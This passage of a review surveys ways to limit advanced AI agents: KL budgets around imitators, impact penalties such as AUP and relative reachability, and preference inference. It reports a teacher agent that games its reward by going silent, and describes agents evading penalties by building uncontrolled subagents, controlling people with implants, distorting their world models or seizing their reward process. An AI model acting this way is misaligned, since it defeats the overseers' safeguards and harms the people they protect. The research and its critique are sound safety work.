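More data helps very slowly, because it helps only by making events no longer new. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in someone's second month of life with the simplest one last month. Last month's event takes only slightly longer to describe. There are always some simple new events, such as the arrival of step one billion. Similarly, self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

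The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within a modest distance, but a sufficiently tight limit on the agent's lifetime divergence would still exclude it. Whether that policy is harmful depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that can maximise its reward only by taking control of the process that supplies it. The idealised learner is also impossible to run in full. They use it as a model of very careful reasoning, and argue that machine learning could fail in the same way as it becomes more careful.

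### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To check part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The student was Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text, and the same model was the teacher's base policy. A second model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as reward. Each conversation ended after 256 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time.

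The researchers had first tried a fixed penalty per nat. The penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore set a strict limit of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the scorer gave its empty reply a neutral 0.5. Because silence uses very few tokens, the teacher could collect many such rewards in one conversation. It also changed from double to single spacing to fit in more. Nearly all the divergence came at the start. After a few empty turns, the base model also assigned high probability to further empty turns, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher couldn't switch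 to silence completely, but it used most of the limit on a partial switch.

A budget of 10 nats ought to exclude anything rarer than about one conversation in 22,000. The researchers find it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing to a student who has just said, "I didn't want to bother you," in even one in 22,000 real conversations. They conclude that the agent was probably much further from real human conversation than from the model of it.

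The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the one with less optimisation behind it.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model v. 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model v. 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

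When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation and kept the budget the same, the divergence per token fell, but empty replies stayed about as frequent for the 10-nat agent and became more frequent for the 20-nat agent. A developer who watched only the divergence per token would have thought the agent had moved closer to the base model.

The harm in this experiment was a teacher being rude, and nobody would seriously want to maximise the reward it used. There were only seven training runs, and the researchers set aside one with a 10-nat budget because its agent had learned too little. The experiment supports the claim that an agent with a small budget can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that the demonstrators would hardly ever show. It doesn't test the further claim that the policies with the highest reward are simple. The researchers acknowledge that silence is simple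 for reasons unrelated to how well it scores.

### A base policy that can decline to act

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy, the querying imitator from the previous section. Because it uses the lowest probability that any of its plausible models gives, it never exceeds the person's own probability for an action, as long as the true model is among them. Dividing by a smaller number makes the KL divergence larger, so

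KL(agent ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ person)

Any agent that stays within its budget for the cautious imitator therefore stays within the same budget for the real person. If the person would never do something, the cautious imitator gives it zero probability, so the agent cannot do it under any finite budget.

In the previous section's example, an imitator that averaged models A, B and C gave the seizure plan a probability of 1%. With that imitator as its base policy and τ = 1, the robot would seize the doors and lifts 99% of the time. It would never seize them with the cautious imitator as its base policy, because models A and B give the plan zero probability.

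The cautious probabilities could all be zero, which would make every action infinitely far from the base policy. The agent must therefore be able to decline to act, and ideally a person would then decide for it. If the designer assigns zero value to an interrupted task, the agent has a reason to act whenever its budget allows.

Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of the cautious imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy. Training several networks and using the lowest probability that any of them gives may be a step towards it. But Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits what a superhuman system could achieve. They aim for performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

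### When a few errors in the reward are enormous

The problems discussed so far come from the base policy. Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can fail even when the base policy is exactly right, if the reward contains errors of a certain kind. They write the reward as the true utility plus an error, and ask how often the error is extremely large.

In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the bell curve, the chance of an extreme value falls at least exponentially as the value grows. In a *heavy-tailed* one, such as that of financial returns, it falls more slowly. Suppose that under the base policy the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. The agent could raise the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. This adds more than 10 to its average reward, with a KL divergence from the base policy of about 0.15 nats. If it instead makes errors above 100,000 happen 0.01% of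 the time, it still gains more than 10, but the divergence is only about 0.002 nats. By targeting even larger errors, it can get the same gain with as small a divergence as it likes. If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ, both strategies would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

In the heavy-tailed case, an agent can therefore earn an enormous reward while behaving almost exactly like the base policy and being no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. But they also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, then true utility grows without limit as the penalty per nat falls towards zero.

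They found similar results for a policy that picks at random among outcomes above a reward threshold, which is essentially what a quantilizer does. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed errors bring the true utility back to the base policy's average, so the selection achieves nothing, although the quantilizer's bound on harm still holds.

Results from real reward models were more reassuring. One such model, Starling, gave 16,000 passages from a Llama-based chatbot rewards that were close to a bell curve. The researchers also searched for nonsense text with an unusually high reward. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have moved the chatbot 13.35 nats from its original behaviour and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so this way of getting a high reward was useless.

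That evidence is limited to text the researchers could find, and their reassuring theorems assume that the error is independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues think it probably isn't. Others have found that optimising a fitted reward too hard makes answers worse, which shouldn't happen if errors are independent and light-tailed. Capping the reward would prevent the catastrophic case, but it can create a new fault. For example, an agent that trades shares under a capped reward has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

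### Limiting where the agent ends up

A penalty on actions can also miss the combined effect of many small departures from the base policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a system that supplies insulin to a simulated diabetic. Its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so it gives slightly less than the base policy at each step, and over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

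They therefore compare how often each policy reaches each state and acts in a particular way there, a quantity known as the *occupancy measure*. They also replace the KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*. If μ is the agent's occupancy measure and μ₀ the base policy's, this is

χ² = the average of (μ/μ₀ − 1) over the states and actions the agent visits

The chi-squared divergence rises much faster than the KL divergence when the agent does something the imitator would rarely do. If the imitator had a one-in-a-million chance of seizing the lifts, a robot that always seized them would have a KL divergence of 13.8 and a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

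The choice comes from a theorem about imperfect rewards, or *proxies*. A proxy is reasonable, on their definition, if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations that the base policy reaches. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow when people drive normally. But self-driving cars that maximise it may block the slip roads, so that traffic on the main road moves freely and everyone on the slip roads waits indefinitely. If each gain over the base policy is measured in standard deviations, then

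gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

With r = 0.8, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5. If this lower bound is negative, the theorem doesn't rule out harm. The designer also has to estimate r, which requires some knowledge of the true reward. For penalties based on actions alone, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no such guarantee is possible.

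They tested the idea in five environments. The table gives the true reward (higher is better), which the agents never saw during training.

| Environment | Base policy | No charge | KL, actions only | Chi-squared, states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
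| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every agent without a penalty did much worse than the base policy. Agents with a KL penalty on actions avoided most of that damage, but did barely better than the base policy in the pandemic task and slightly worse in the insulin task. Penalising both states and actions worked better in both tasks. A chatbot that gives a single answer has no later states, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent and only switching from KL to chi-squared made a difference. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more as developers train language models over long conversations and with tools.

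These figures are for the penalty that worked best in each case, judged by a true reward that a real designer wouldn't have. The new penalty worked over a wider range of settings, so a poor guess at the right setting does less harm. But it is harder to calculate, because it requires training a separate network to estimate how far the agent's states differ from the base policy's.

A better measure of distance doesn't make up for a poor imitator. Suppose the robot's penalty is 0.5 times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. If the imitator gives the seizure plan a one-in-a-million chance, the penalty for always seizing the lifts is 500, so the robot walks round the vase. But the penalty is only about 5 if the imitator gives the plan a one-in-a-hundred chance, as the average of models A, B and C did. Subtracting that from the reward of 10 leaves about 5, still far more than the 0.8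 for walking round the vase, so the robot seizes the lifts.

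## Does searching every possible action help or harm?

An impact penalty has to limit side effects even when the agent follows the best plan its search can find, while an imitator chooses only what people would choose. Which design is safer depends on the plans that people never try, some of which are better than the ones they do try.

Two more plans for the delivery robot show how searching every possible action can help or harm. The robot could deliver the parcels before the office opens, when the corridors are empty and it can keep well away from the vase. No demonstrator has done this, because nobody works at that hour. The robot could also build a second robot to seize the doors and lifts for it, and the designer's formula might leave out nearly all of the resulting change. The numbers are again invented, and the last column uses λ = 2 and caps the task reward at 1.

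| Plan | Reward | Measured impact | How often people choose it | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk round the vase | 0.8 | 0.3 | 95% | 0.2 |
| Deliver before the office opens | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0% | 0.8 |
| Seize the doors and lifts | 10 | 4 | 0% | −7 |
| Build a second robot to seize them | 10 | 0.05 | 0% | 0.9 |

The search finds a plan faster and safer than anything the imitator would do, but selects a far worse one. Capping the reward doesn't help, because the error is in the measured impact.

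A more thorough search makes such errors more likely to matter. Suppose the formula rates one plan in a million too favorably. An agent that compares ten random plans has a one in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan, while one that compares ten million almost certainly will.

Lindner and colleagues point out that making the agent worse at prediction doesn't solve the problem, because an agent has to foresee side effects to avoid them. They conclude that an agent with very accurate predictions needs an equally intelligent penalty. A crude penalty can also stop such an agent from acting. If the agent can foresee how each of its movements will alter the weather, it may receive a large penalty for any movement. If the designer then lowers λ until the agent moves, the penalty may no longer prevent serious harm.

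### Building a second agent

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the low-impact proposals described earlier, worked out the second-robot loophole in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). In his gridworld, a robot stands beside three parts that it can assemble into a *subagent*, a second robot with the same abilities. The first robot earns its task reward when any robot steps on a blue button. Its penalty is a simple form of AUP whose one auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto a red button as soon as possible. With an invented discount factor of 0.9, that goal is worth 0.43 at the start, eight steps from the red button, and 0.9 when the robot is one step away.

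Under the stepwise baseline, a robot that does nothing gets no penalty, because it is in the same state that doing nothing would have led to. The robot can therefore build the subagent and then do nothing while the subagent acts without restriction. Only building the subagent could bring a penalty, and the robot avoids that by programming the subagent to wait two turns before acting. During those turns, the robot could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so the value of the auxiliary goal doesn't change.

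The choice of deviation measure makes no difference. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another of Armstrong's posts, explains that two identical states differ by zero under AUP, relative reachability and a comparison of billions of features. To get past relative reachability, the subagent might also need to be told to hold still if the first robot starts taking it apart. The first robot could then still return to a world without a subagent, though it never tries. When the subagent later breaks a vase, the vase is broken in the baseline too, because the first robot does nothing in both cases.

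A commenter on that post replies that a stepwise baseline needs inaction rollouts anyway. With these rollouts, the robot compares a future in which it switches on the subagent and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing throughout. The commenter suggests an auxiliary goal that rewards reaching any state except the one before the subagent existed. In a world where nothing else moves, doing nothing never achieves that goal but switching on the subagent does, so the robot receives a penalty.

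Armstrong objects that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which he thinks is impossible. The commenter has a good answer, that the designer only has to identify the starting state. Armstrong's other objection is harder to answer. Building a subagent has to be penalised more than the safe alternatives, and it may not be. On a winding road, inaction rollouts penalise a self-driving car for every turn of the wheel, because without the turn it would have crashed. If each of 20 turns adds a penalty of 0.05, the total penalty for driving is 1. Creating a subagent to do the driving might bring a single penalty of 0.3, so the car creates one. The commenter accepts that inaction rollouts have this fault and that it needs fixing.

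Lindner and colleagues suggest rollouts in which the agent continues with its own policy instead of doing nothing, so that a robot that jumps can also plan its landing. That might remove the repeated penalty for steering. But once the subagent exists, the first robot's policy is to do nothing, so Armstrong expects these rollouts to work just like inaction rollouts.

With inaction from the start as the baseline, the penalty no longer vanishes when the robot stops acting. In one of Armstrong's layouts, the short corridor to the blue button runs past the red one. If the robot goes that way, the value of its auxiliary goal rises from 0.43 to 0.9, and it is penalized for the difference. But a subagent can take the short corridor without causing any penalty, because the formula measures only what the first robot could achieve, and that robot is still eight steps from the red button.

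This works only if the first robot can't give the subagent orders. If it could tell the subagent to step on the red button, the first robot's auxiliary goal would have a value of 0.9 as the subagent passed the button. The penalty therefore gives the robot a reason to build an agent it doesn't control, which its designers would not want.

The penalty still partly constrains the subagent. If the subagent headed for the red button, the first robot could achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting, and the penalty would rise. So a limit on what the robot *could* do becomes a weaker limit on what the subagent *does*. In an earlier example of Armstrong's, the robot is not allowed to press the red button or gain the ability to teleport. The subagent can't press the button either, but it can learn to teleport.

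A penalty on losses works better against subagents. If the robot gives the subagent its only pair of legs, the robot can no longer reach the red button, so the value of its auxiliary goal falls to zero. The robot can avoid that penalty by building a subagent that obeys it, but then the robot has not lost any ability. The table shows how a subagent affects each kind of penalty.

| Deviation measure | Stepwise inaction without rollouts | Inaction from the start |
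|---|---|---|
| Features of the world | Penalty vanishes | Penalty still works |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Penalty vanishes | Penalty still works |
| AUP, gains and losses | Penalty vanishes | Limit on losses works; limit on power mostly fails |

Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine the purpose of AUP much more than that of relative reachability, which was never meant to limit power. *Low-impact agency* argues that any power an agent gains through a subagent weakens relative reachability too, because a powerful enough agent can keep all its options open while changing a great deal.

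The loophole doesn't require a second agent. A robot that disables its own steering can roll straight past the red button, because it can no longer turn aside to press it. In general, if a penalty depends on what the agent could do later, the agent can lower it by giving up some of its own future choices. Armstrong grants that with many auxiliary goals the agent would have to satisfy many conditions at once, but he found several such tricks himself and expects a powerful agent to find more. The agent only has to bring the penalty below that of other useful plans, not all the way to zero.

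One suggested repair is to remove the no-op from AUP's formula, so that the agent can't use the comparison with doing nothing to avoid a penalty. The commenter who suggested this noted that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from getting better at the auxiliary goals, because the formula doesn't distinguish people from subagents. The commenter compares this to deciding who is to blame when a couple's son breaks a vase, which depends on his age and much else. On this view, a measure would need some of that detail to work in complex settings.

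A later version of AUP replaces the random auxiliary goals with the agent's own task reward. The subagent trick works because the formula measures a different ability from the one the agent wants. If both are the ability to earn the task reward, the agent can't get better at earning it without raising the penalty. But this version no longer protects vases, since the task reward doesn't depend on them. Critics also suspect that the agent would do nothing at high values of λ and pursue its reward without restraint at low ones.

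*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) makes a form of AUP one of five separate objectives. The others are deferring to people, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, and a limited task reward. The objectives are weighted so that no task reward can outweigh the AUP objective, which prevents the agent from accepting a large impact in return for a large reward. But if a subagent keeps the measured impact at zero, giving impact more weight changes nothing, and the other objectives have to prevent the harm.

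The repair that best withstands the argument is to measure features of the world itself and compare them with what they would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. It then doesn't matter who caused a change. But this baseline leads to offsetting, which the designer has to accept, and the agent may find another way to keep the features steady.

### Controlling people to keep the measurements steady

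*Low-impact agency* observes that an agent doesn't have to build anything if it can persuade a person to act for it. It can also control people to prevent them from reacting to what it has done.

Suppose an AI finds a treatment for cancer, and its penalty adds up the changes in 1,000 features of the world. As people discuss the treatment, invest in it and change their plans, 400 features shift by 0.1 each, for a total of 40. If the AI also put implants in people's brains to make them behave as they would have without the treatment, those 400 features would return to normal. Five others, such as the amount of metal in people's heads, might shift by 1 each. The total would be 5 instead of 40, so the AI would prefer to control people.

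This defeats any penalty that adds up many small changes. Relative reachability doesn't prevent this either if it counts only losses, since control over people gives the AI more options. AUP does penalise the AI for gaining this control. But the AI could again restrict its own future actions, for example by setting up a long series of persuasive messages that it can't later alter.

The AI can match a do-nothing baseline without controlling anyone, but the baseline stops helping once the AI does something useful, because people will react to what it does. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure offers some further protection because it depends on the largest change in any one feature, not the total. In the example, leaving people alone would score 0.1 and the implants would score 1. However, persuasion might change people's behaviour without changing any feature by more than 0.1. The protection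 therefore depends on which features the designer lists, and the AI has a strong incentive to look for what the list leaves out.

### The ceiling on imitation

An imitator avoids these schemes if its demonstrators would never attempt them. But it also misses the early-morning delivery, as does a quantilizer built on the same human behaviour. A perfect imitator can outdo the people it copies only by working faster and avoiding their lapses.

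In the long run, this makes it hard for imitators to compete with agents that search for themselves. Imitators need demonstrations from experts, whose time is expensive, while non-experts can often judge whether a result is good. Records of demonstrations also leave out most of an expert's thinking. If a chemist solves a problem by remembering a similar one from another field, the record may contain the solution but not the memory that led to it.

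Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, propose a way to raise this ceiling. They treat a language model as a predictor of what people would write in given circumstances, so its users can describe circumstances in which people would do unusually good work, including some that nobody has recorded. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, a research group, it wrote a report that supposedly contained a full solution. The description of the author can therefore change the kind of answer a model gives, but this example doesn't show that the second answer was any better.

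Hubinger and colleagues hope the method can match what a group of highly capable people could achieve in perfect conditions over perhaps five years. They don't expect it to work beyond that, because the model would no longer assign a high probability to people having done the work. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to a hostile AI already existing that could fake whatever the prompt describes. If people had a one in 100 chance of producing the work, the probability that the hostile AI wrote it is only 9%. If their chance was one in 100,000, that probability rises to 99%, and the model will mostly write what such an AI would write.

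The user can't avoid this problem by asking for one year of research at a time and feeding each result back in. A year's worth of research that appears overnight is even less likely to be human work than research that took a year. Making several short predictions in parallel does avoid the problem, but only for work that people can divide up.

The proposal also applies only to models that still predict people, and Hubinger and colleagues say they don't know when a model still counts as a predictor after reinforcement learning.

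### When the copy is weaker than the original

Paul Christiano's essay *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, raises a different problem, that a machine may be unable to copy a person exactly even if it is better than people at many things. Christiano grants that an agent that does only what its user would do is very unlikely to plot a takeover, and that this safeguard is simple and robust. He also thinks designers could raise the limit on the imitator's abilities by having it copy a person who already has help from an AI.

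He imagines a person showing a robot how to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it takes ten seconds. It can also knock them over exactly as the person does.

By several natural standards, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time, even though the designer wants it to stack them slowly. The person knocks them over 5% of the time and never stacks them slowly. If the robot always knocks them over, the KL divergence of its behaviour from the person's is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. If it ever stacks them slowly, the divergence is infinite.

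This matters for safety as well as usefulness. If the machine had to stop a car but could not brake as well as a person, the failure it could copy most faithfully would be a crash. Copying a person helped by an AI makes the problem worse, because the pair is harder to match than a person alone.

Christiano's fallback is to have the machine maximise a score for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes one way to do this. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert from every policy the machine has tried so far, and the machine searches for a new policy that the classifier labels as the expert. A classifier that detected speed would still score the failing robot above the slow one, so the designer would need a human judge or a better standard. Either way, the machine is again searching for the highest score, and a strong search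 may find behaviour that is wrongly scored as good.

### Whether limited usefulness is enough

Defenders of imitation can reply that an assistant with human abilities is useful enough, which is convincing for bounded tasks. In the delivery example, an imitator earns 0.8 on average and the early-morning plan earns 1.0, and few offices would risk losing control of their doors for the difference. Christiano's objection still applies, but designers can test for it by checking whether the machine can physically do what its demonstrators do.

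The reply is less certain when applied to the earlier suggestion that imitators could research how to make other AI safe until better methods replace them. Hubinger and colleagues hope that the strongest human-level work will be enough to align the next generation of models. This assumes that a good human team could solve the problem, and that developers who use less restricted agents don't build that generation first. An imitator of researchers would also copy their mistakes, and many fast copies of it would repeat the same mistakes.

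An experiment that gave a strong planner the means to build other agents could do much to settle the dispute over search. *Low-impact agency* calls for research into whether impact measures fail when an agent is capable enough. Researchers first tested AUP in gridworlds where the agent had no means of building another, so AUP's success there is little evidence on this point.

Researchers could start in Armstrong's world, with its loose parts and two buttons. They could try each baseline with each deviation measure, let the planner look further ahead in each round, and record the penalty and a hidden score for the damage. If the damage grew while the penalty stayed low, the search would be defeating the measure. If the penalty still worked when the planner could also persuade simulated people, the case for letting agents search freely would be much stronger. Researchers could also train an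 imitator in the same world and count how many of the planner's safe and useful plans it never tried.

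## What each design must know about the state of the world

A harmful plan can escape an impact penalty because the agent's search was clever or because nobody told the agent what to look at. To apply the penalty, the agent must predict what would have happened without its involvement, have a description of the world in which harmful changes show up, and observe enough of the world to use both. An imitator doesn't need the predictions, but it must observe whatever the demonstrator's choices depended on.

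### What the description leaves out

Suppose the delivery robot has to deliver a payroll list to a manager across the office. The designer assigns an impact of 0.1 to each object that ends up out of place, and λ is 2. These numbers are also invented.

| Plan | Reward | Objects moved | Measured impact | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the sealed envelope, pushing three chairs aside | 0.8 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
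| Read the list out over the loudspeakers | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

If an office robot reads out everyone's salary, a penalty that counts moved objects can't register the leak, even if the robot predicted the position of every chair correctly. Relative reachability should register it if the state description includes what the staff know, since nobody can make them forget what they heard. If the description covers only objects, the office is in the same state before and after the leak, so no state has become unreachable. AUP registers the leak only if one of its auxiliary goals depends on the salaries staying secret.

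The designer could add a feature that counts the people who know the salaries. This works if the designer thinks of it in advance and the robot can estimate what people know, which it can't observe directly with a camera.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar fault in a gridworld where a toy train runs along a track. The features included the train's location and whether it was broken. An agent penalised for any departure from the starting features broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. An agent penalised using relative reachability left the train alone, because breaking it is irreversible.

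Too much detail can also be a problem, as it was for the agent that could foresee its effect on the weather. Lindner and colleagues say that software that forecasts online sales, for example, should track broad groups of customers instead of each customer. But they doubt that designers can keep the description coarse, because an advanced system may predict better with features of its own, and the designer would then lose control over how detailed they are.

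The agent's model of the world is another weak point, and *Low-impact agency* finds little research on it. As the model changes, the same formula may measure something different. The review compares this to a person who loses their religion and no longer considers private blasphemy a grave act. It also warns that an agent has an incentive to distort its model so that its impact looks small. If the robot's model wrongly showed the loudspeakers as unplugged, the robot would predict no leak.

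### Learning what matters from the room itself

Designers can have a neural network learn a description of the world instead of listing its features themselves. The SafeLife version of AUP did this by compressing everything the agent saw into one number. But a network can't encode what the sensors miss, and compression may discard small details that people care about.

Shah and colleagues infer what people want from the state of the room when the robot arrives, since people have usually been living or working there and have arranged it to suit themselves. Their method still needs hand-written features and a correct model of how the world works. It assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of those features, and that the person usually chose actions that earned high reward. For any set of weights, the robot calculates how likely such a person was to leave the room as it is now, counting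 every sequence of past actions that could have led there. It then picks the weights that make the present state most likely and adds the resulting reward to its task reward.

For example, a person who didn't care about a vase might have an even chance of breaking it on each trip across the room. The vase would then have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten trips. If it is still whole after ten trips, the robot has strong evidence that the person was avoiding it. A vase in a corner that nobody crosses would survive whether or not the person cared about it, so the robot learns nothing from its survival.

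Shah and colleagues compared this method with two penalties, after tuning the balance between the task and the added term for each.

| What the agent should do | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on its direct route | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, which its reward doesn't mention | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
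| Harvest apples, with no task reward at all | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase the person never went near | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

A penalty can only hold an agent back, whereas inferred preferences can also lead it to do something useful. Shah and colleagues aren't sure this is desirable, since the robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given. The failure in the last row disappeared when the robot didn't know where the person had started, because it then considered routes that passed the vase. The method can't detect preferences that people never had to act on, such as wanting oxygen in the atmosphere. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for household robots but could matter more for very capable systems.

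*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written features with a learned encoder, and the known model of the world with learned models that work backwards from a state to the actions that probably produced it. From a single state, its algorithm reproduced a particular skill in a physics simulator. This extends the idea beyond gridworlds, although reproducing a movement is a different problem from knowing which side effects to avoid.

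### Treating the problem as uncertainty about the goal

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, start from the agent's ignorance of the true goal. They describe a game in which the designer knows the true reward and reveals it at some later step. Until then, the agent has only a probability distribution over possible rewards. If the chance of learning the true one is p at every step, the agent does best by maximising

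R′(s) = (1 − p) · (average reward in s) + p · (average best return from s)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Both averages are over the possible rewards. The second term measures how well the agent could do once it knows the goal, so the agent has a reason to keep its options open even without a separate penalty.

Suppose the delivery robot will wait in one of two states until it learns the goal. With the vase whole, the average reward is 0.8 and the average best return is 10. With the vase broken, they are 1.0 and 6. If p is 0.1, so that the wait averages ten steps, R′ is 1.72 with the vase whole and 1.50 with it broken. If p is 0.01, R′ is 0.89 with the vase whole and 1.05 with it broken, so the robot breaks the vase. The value of p therefore serves much of the same purpose as λ, and a designer can estimate it from how soon a correction is likely to come.

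Turner and colleagues used this game to evaluate AUP in two gridworlds, drawing 1,000 random goals and revealing the true goal at step 10. AUP beat an agent without a penalty on 78% of the goals in the Box world, but on only 49% in the world where a person paces up and down. The researchers don't know why the results differ.

In the game, the agent doesn't know the goal but is assumed to see the whole state. The leaked payroll would count only if the state included who knows the salaries and some of the possible goals depended on that. Turner and colleagues accept that the distribution over goals is hard to specify. They also warn that an agent rewarded for keeping its options open may prevent people from correcting it. This can't happen in the game, because the agent is assumed to have no influence over when the designer reveals the goal.

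### When most of the world is out of sight

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that existing impact measures can't be the basis for regulating advanced agents, because they require the agent to observe the state. An agent can do this in a gridworld, but one working in the open world sees only a small part of what it affects. Nobody knows which features would warn of a global catastrophe either, since nobody can list all the ways one might begin.

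Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before a person has to step in. Designers choose the available actions, and the agent can easily count the ones it takes. In the simplest version, regulators would allow T actions in a row once they had enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions was very safe, whatever the starting state.

Basing the penalty on what the agent believes instead of what it sees answers part of this objection. If the robot thinks there is a 10% chance of a vase behind a closed door, and breaking the vase would have an impact of 0.5, it can count an expected impact of 0.05 for pushing the door open. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure similarly compares probabilities. Lindner and colleagues also recommended using the agent's beliefs, though in 2021 they knew of no practical penalty that did so. But this approach doesn't help with harms the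 robot's model cannot represent, which are the more serious part of Osogami's objection.

A limit on actions has a similar difficulty. With ten possible actions there are 10¹⁹ sequences of 19 actions, too many to test, so regulators would have to generalise from a tiny sample. The robot also needs only one action to leak the payroll, which is to read it out over the loudspeakers. Osogami expects designers to exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves, but using the loudspeakers is harmless on most days. Whether it does harm depends on what the robot reads out, and therefore on the state. However, Osogami is concerned with human extinction rather than payroll leaks, and offers the limit only as a starting point.

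### What an imitator has to see

An imitator would probably not read out the payroll, because employees don't. It needs no model of how the staff would react, but it needs the cues people use. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) points out that most imitation methods assume the imitator's observations match the expert's. In one of its examples, a car can't imitate a driver because the driver knows the speed limit, which the car doesn't observe.

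An imitator that makes queries may not notice that it lacks a cue the demonstrator uses. For example, suppose a cleaner runs a floor-washing machine in the right-hand corridor half the time. Employees go left when they hear the machine and right otherwise. A robot without a microphone learns only that people go left half the time. If all its models of the demonstrator agree on this, the robot never asks, and it walks onto the wet floor on a quarter of its trips.

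Giving the imitator more information can also make it perform worse. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two cars that learn from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. The other sees only the road, learns to brake for pedestrians, and drives better. The first car's mistake is called *causal confusion* because the car treats an effect of braking as the cause.

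This mistake is hard to detect from the recordings. If the driver brakes for ten steps in every hundred, a policy that brakes whenever the light is already on will be wrong only on the first step of braking and the first step after it, so it matches the driver 98% of the time. When the policy drives by itself, the light never comes on, so the policy never brakes.

De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which another team trained driving policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The policy that also saw the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than the one that didn't. When it drove, it covered little more than half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely. A designer who judged the two policies only by how well they predicted recordings would have chosen the worse one.

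To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues train a network that can ignore any chosen part of its input, then test which parts it should ignore. They either let the resulting policies act and compare their total rewards, or ask the expert about states where the policies disagree. Letting the policies act recovered much of the lost performance in five simulated tasks, but asking the expert didn't help in the Atari games. Letting the policies act loses some of the advantages of imitation, because it requires a reward and the freedom to make mistakes. It also works best when the system can separate its observations into distinct factors.

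*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that practical work of this kind assumes the hidden cause is in the observations or can be observed directly. A car that can't see pedestrians gains nothing by ignoring the brake light. Agents that infer a reward from people have the same problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes causal confusion in three robot tasks where the agent inferred the reward from people's comparisons of behaviour, even when there were many comparisons.

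### Mistaking its own choices for evidence

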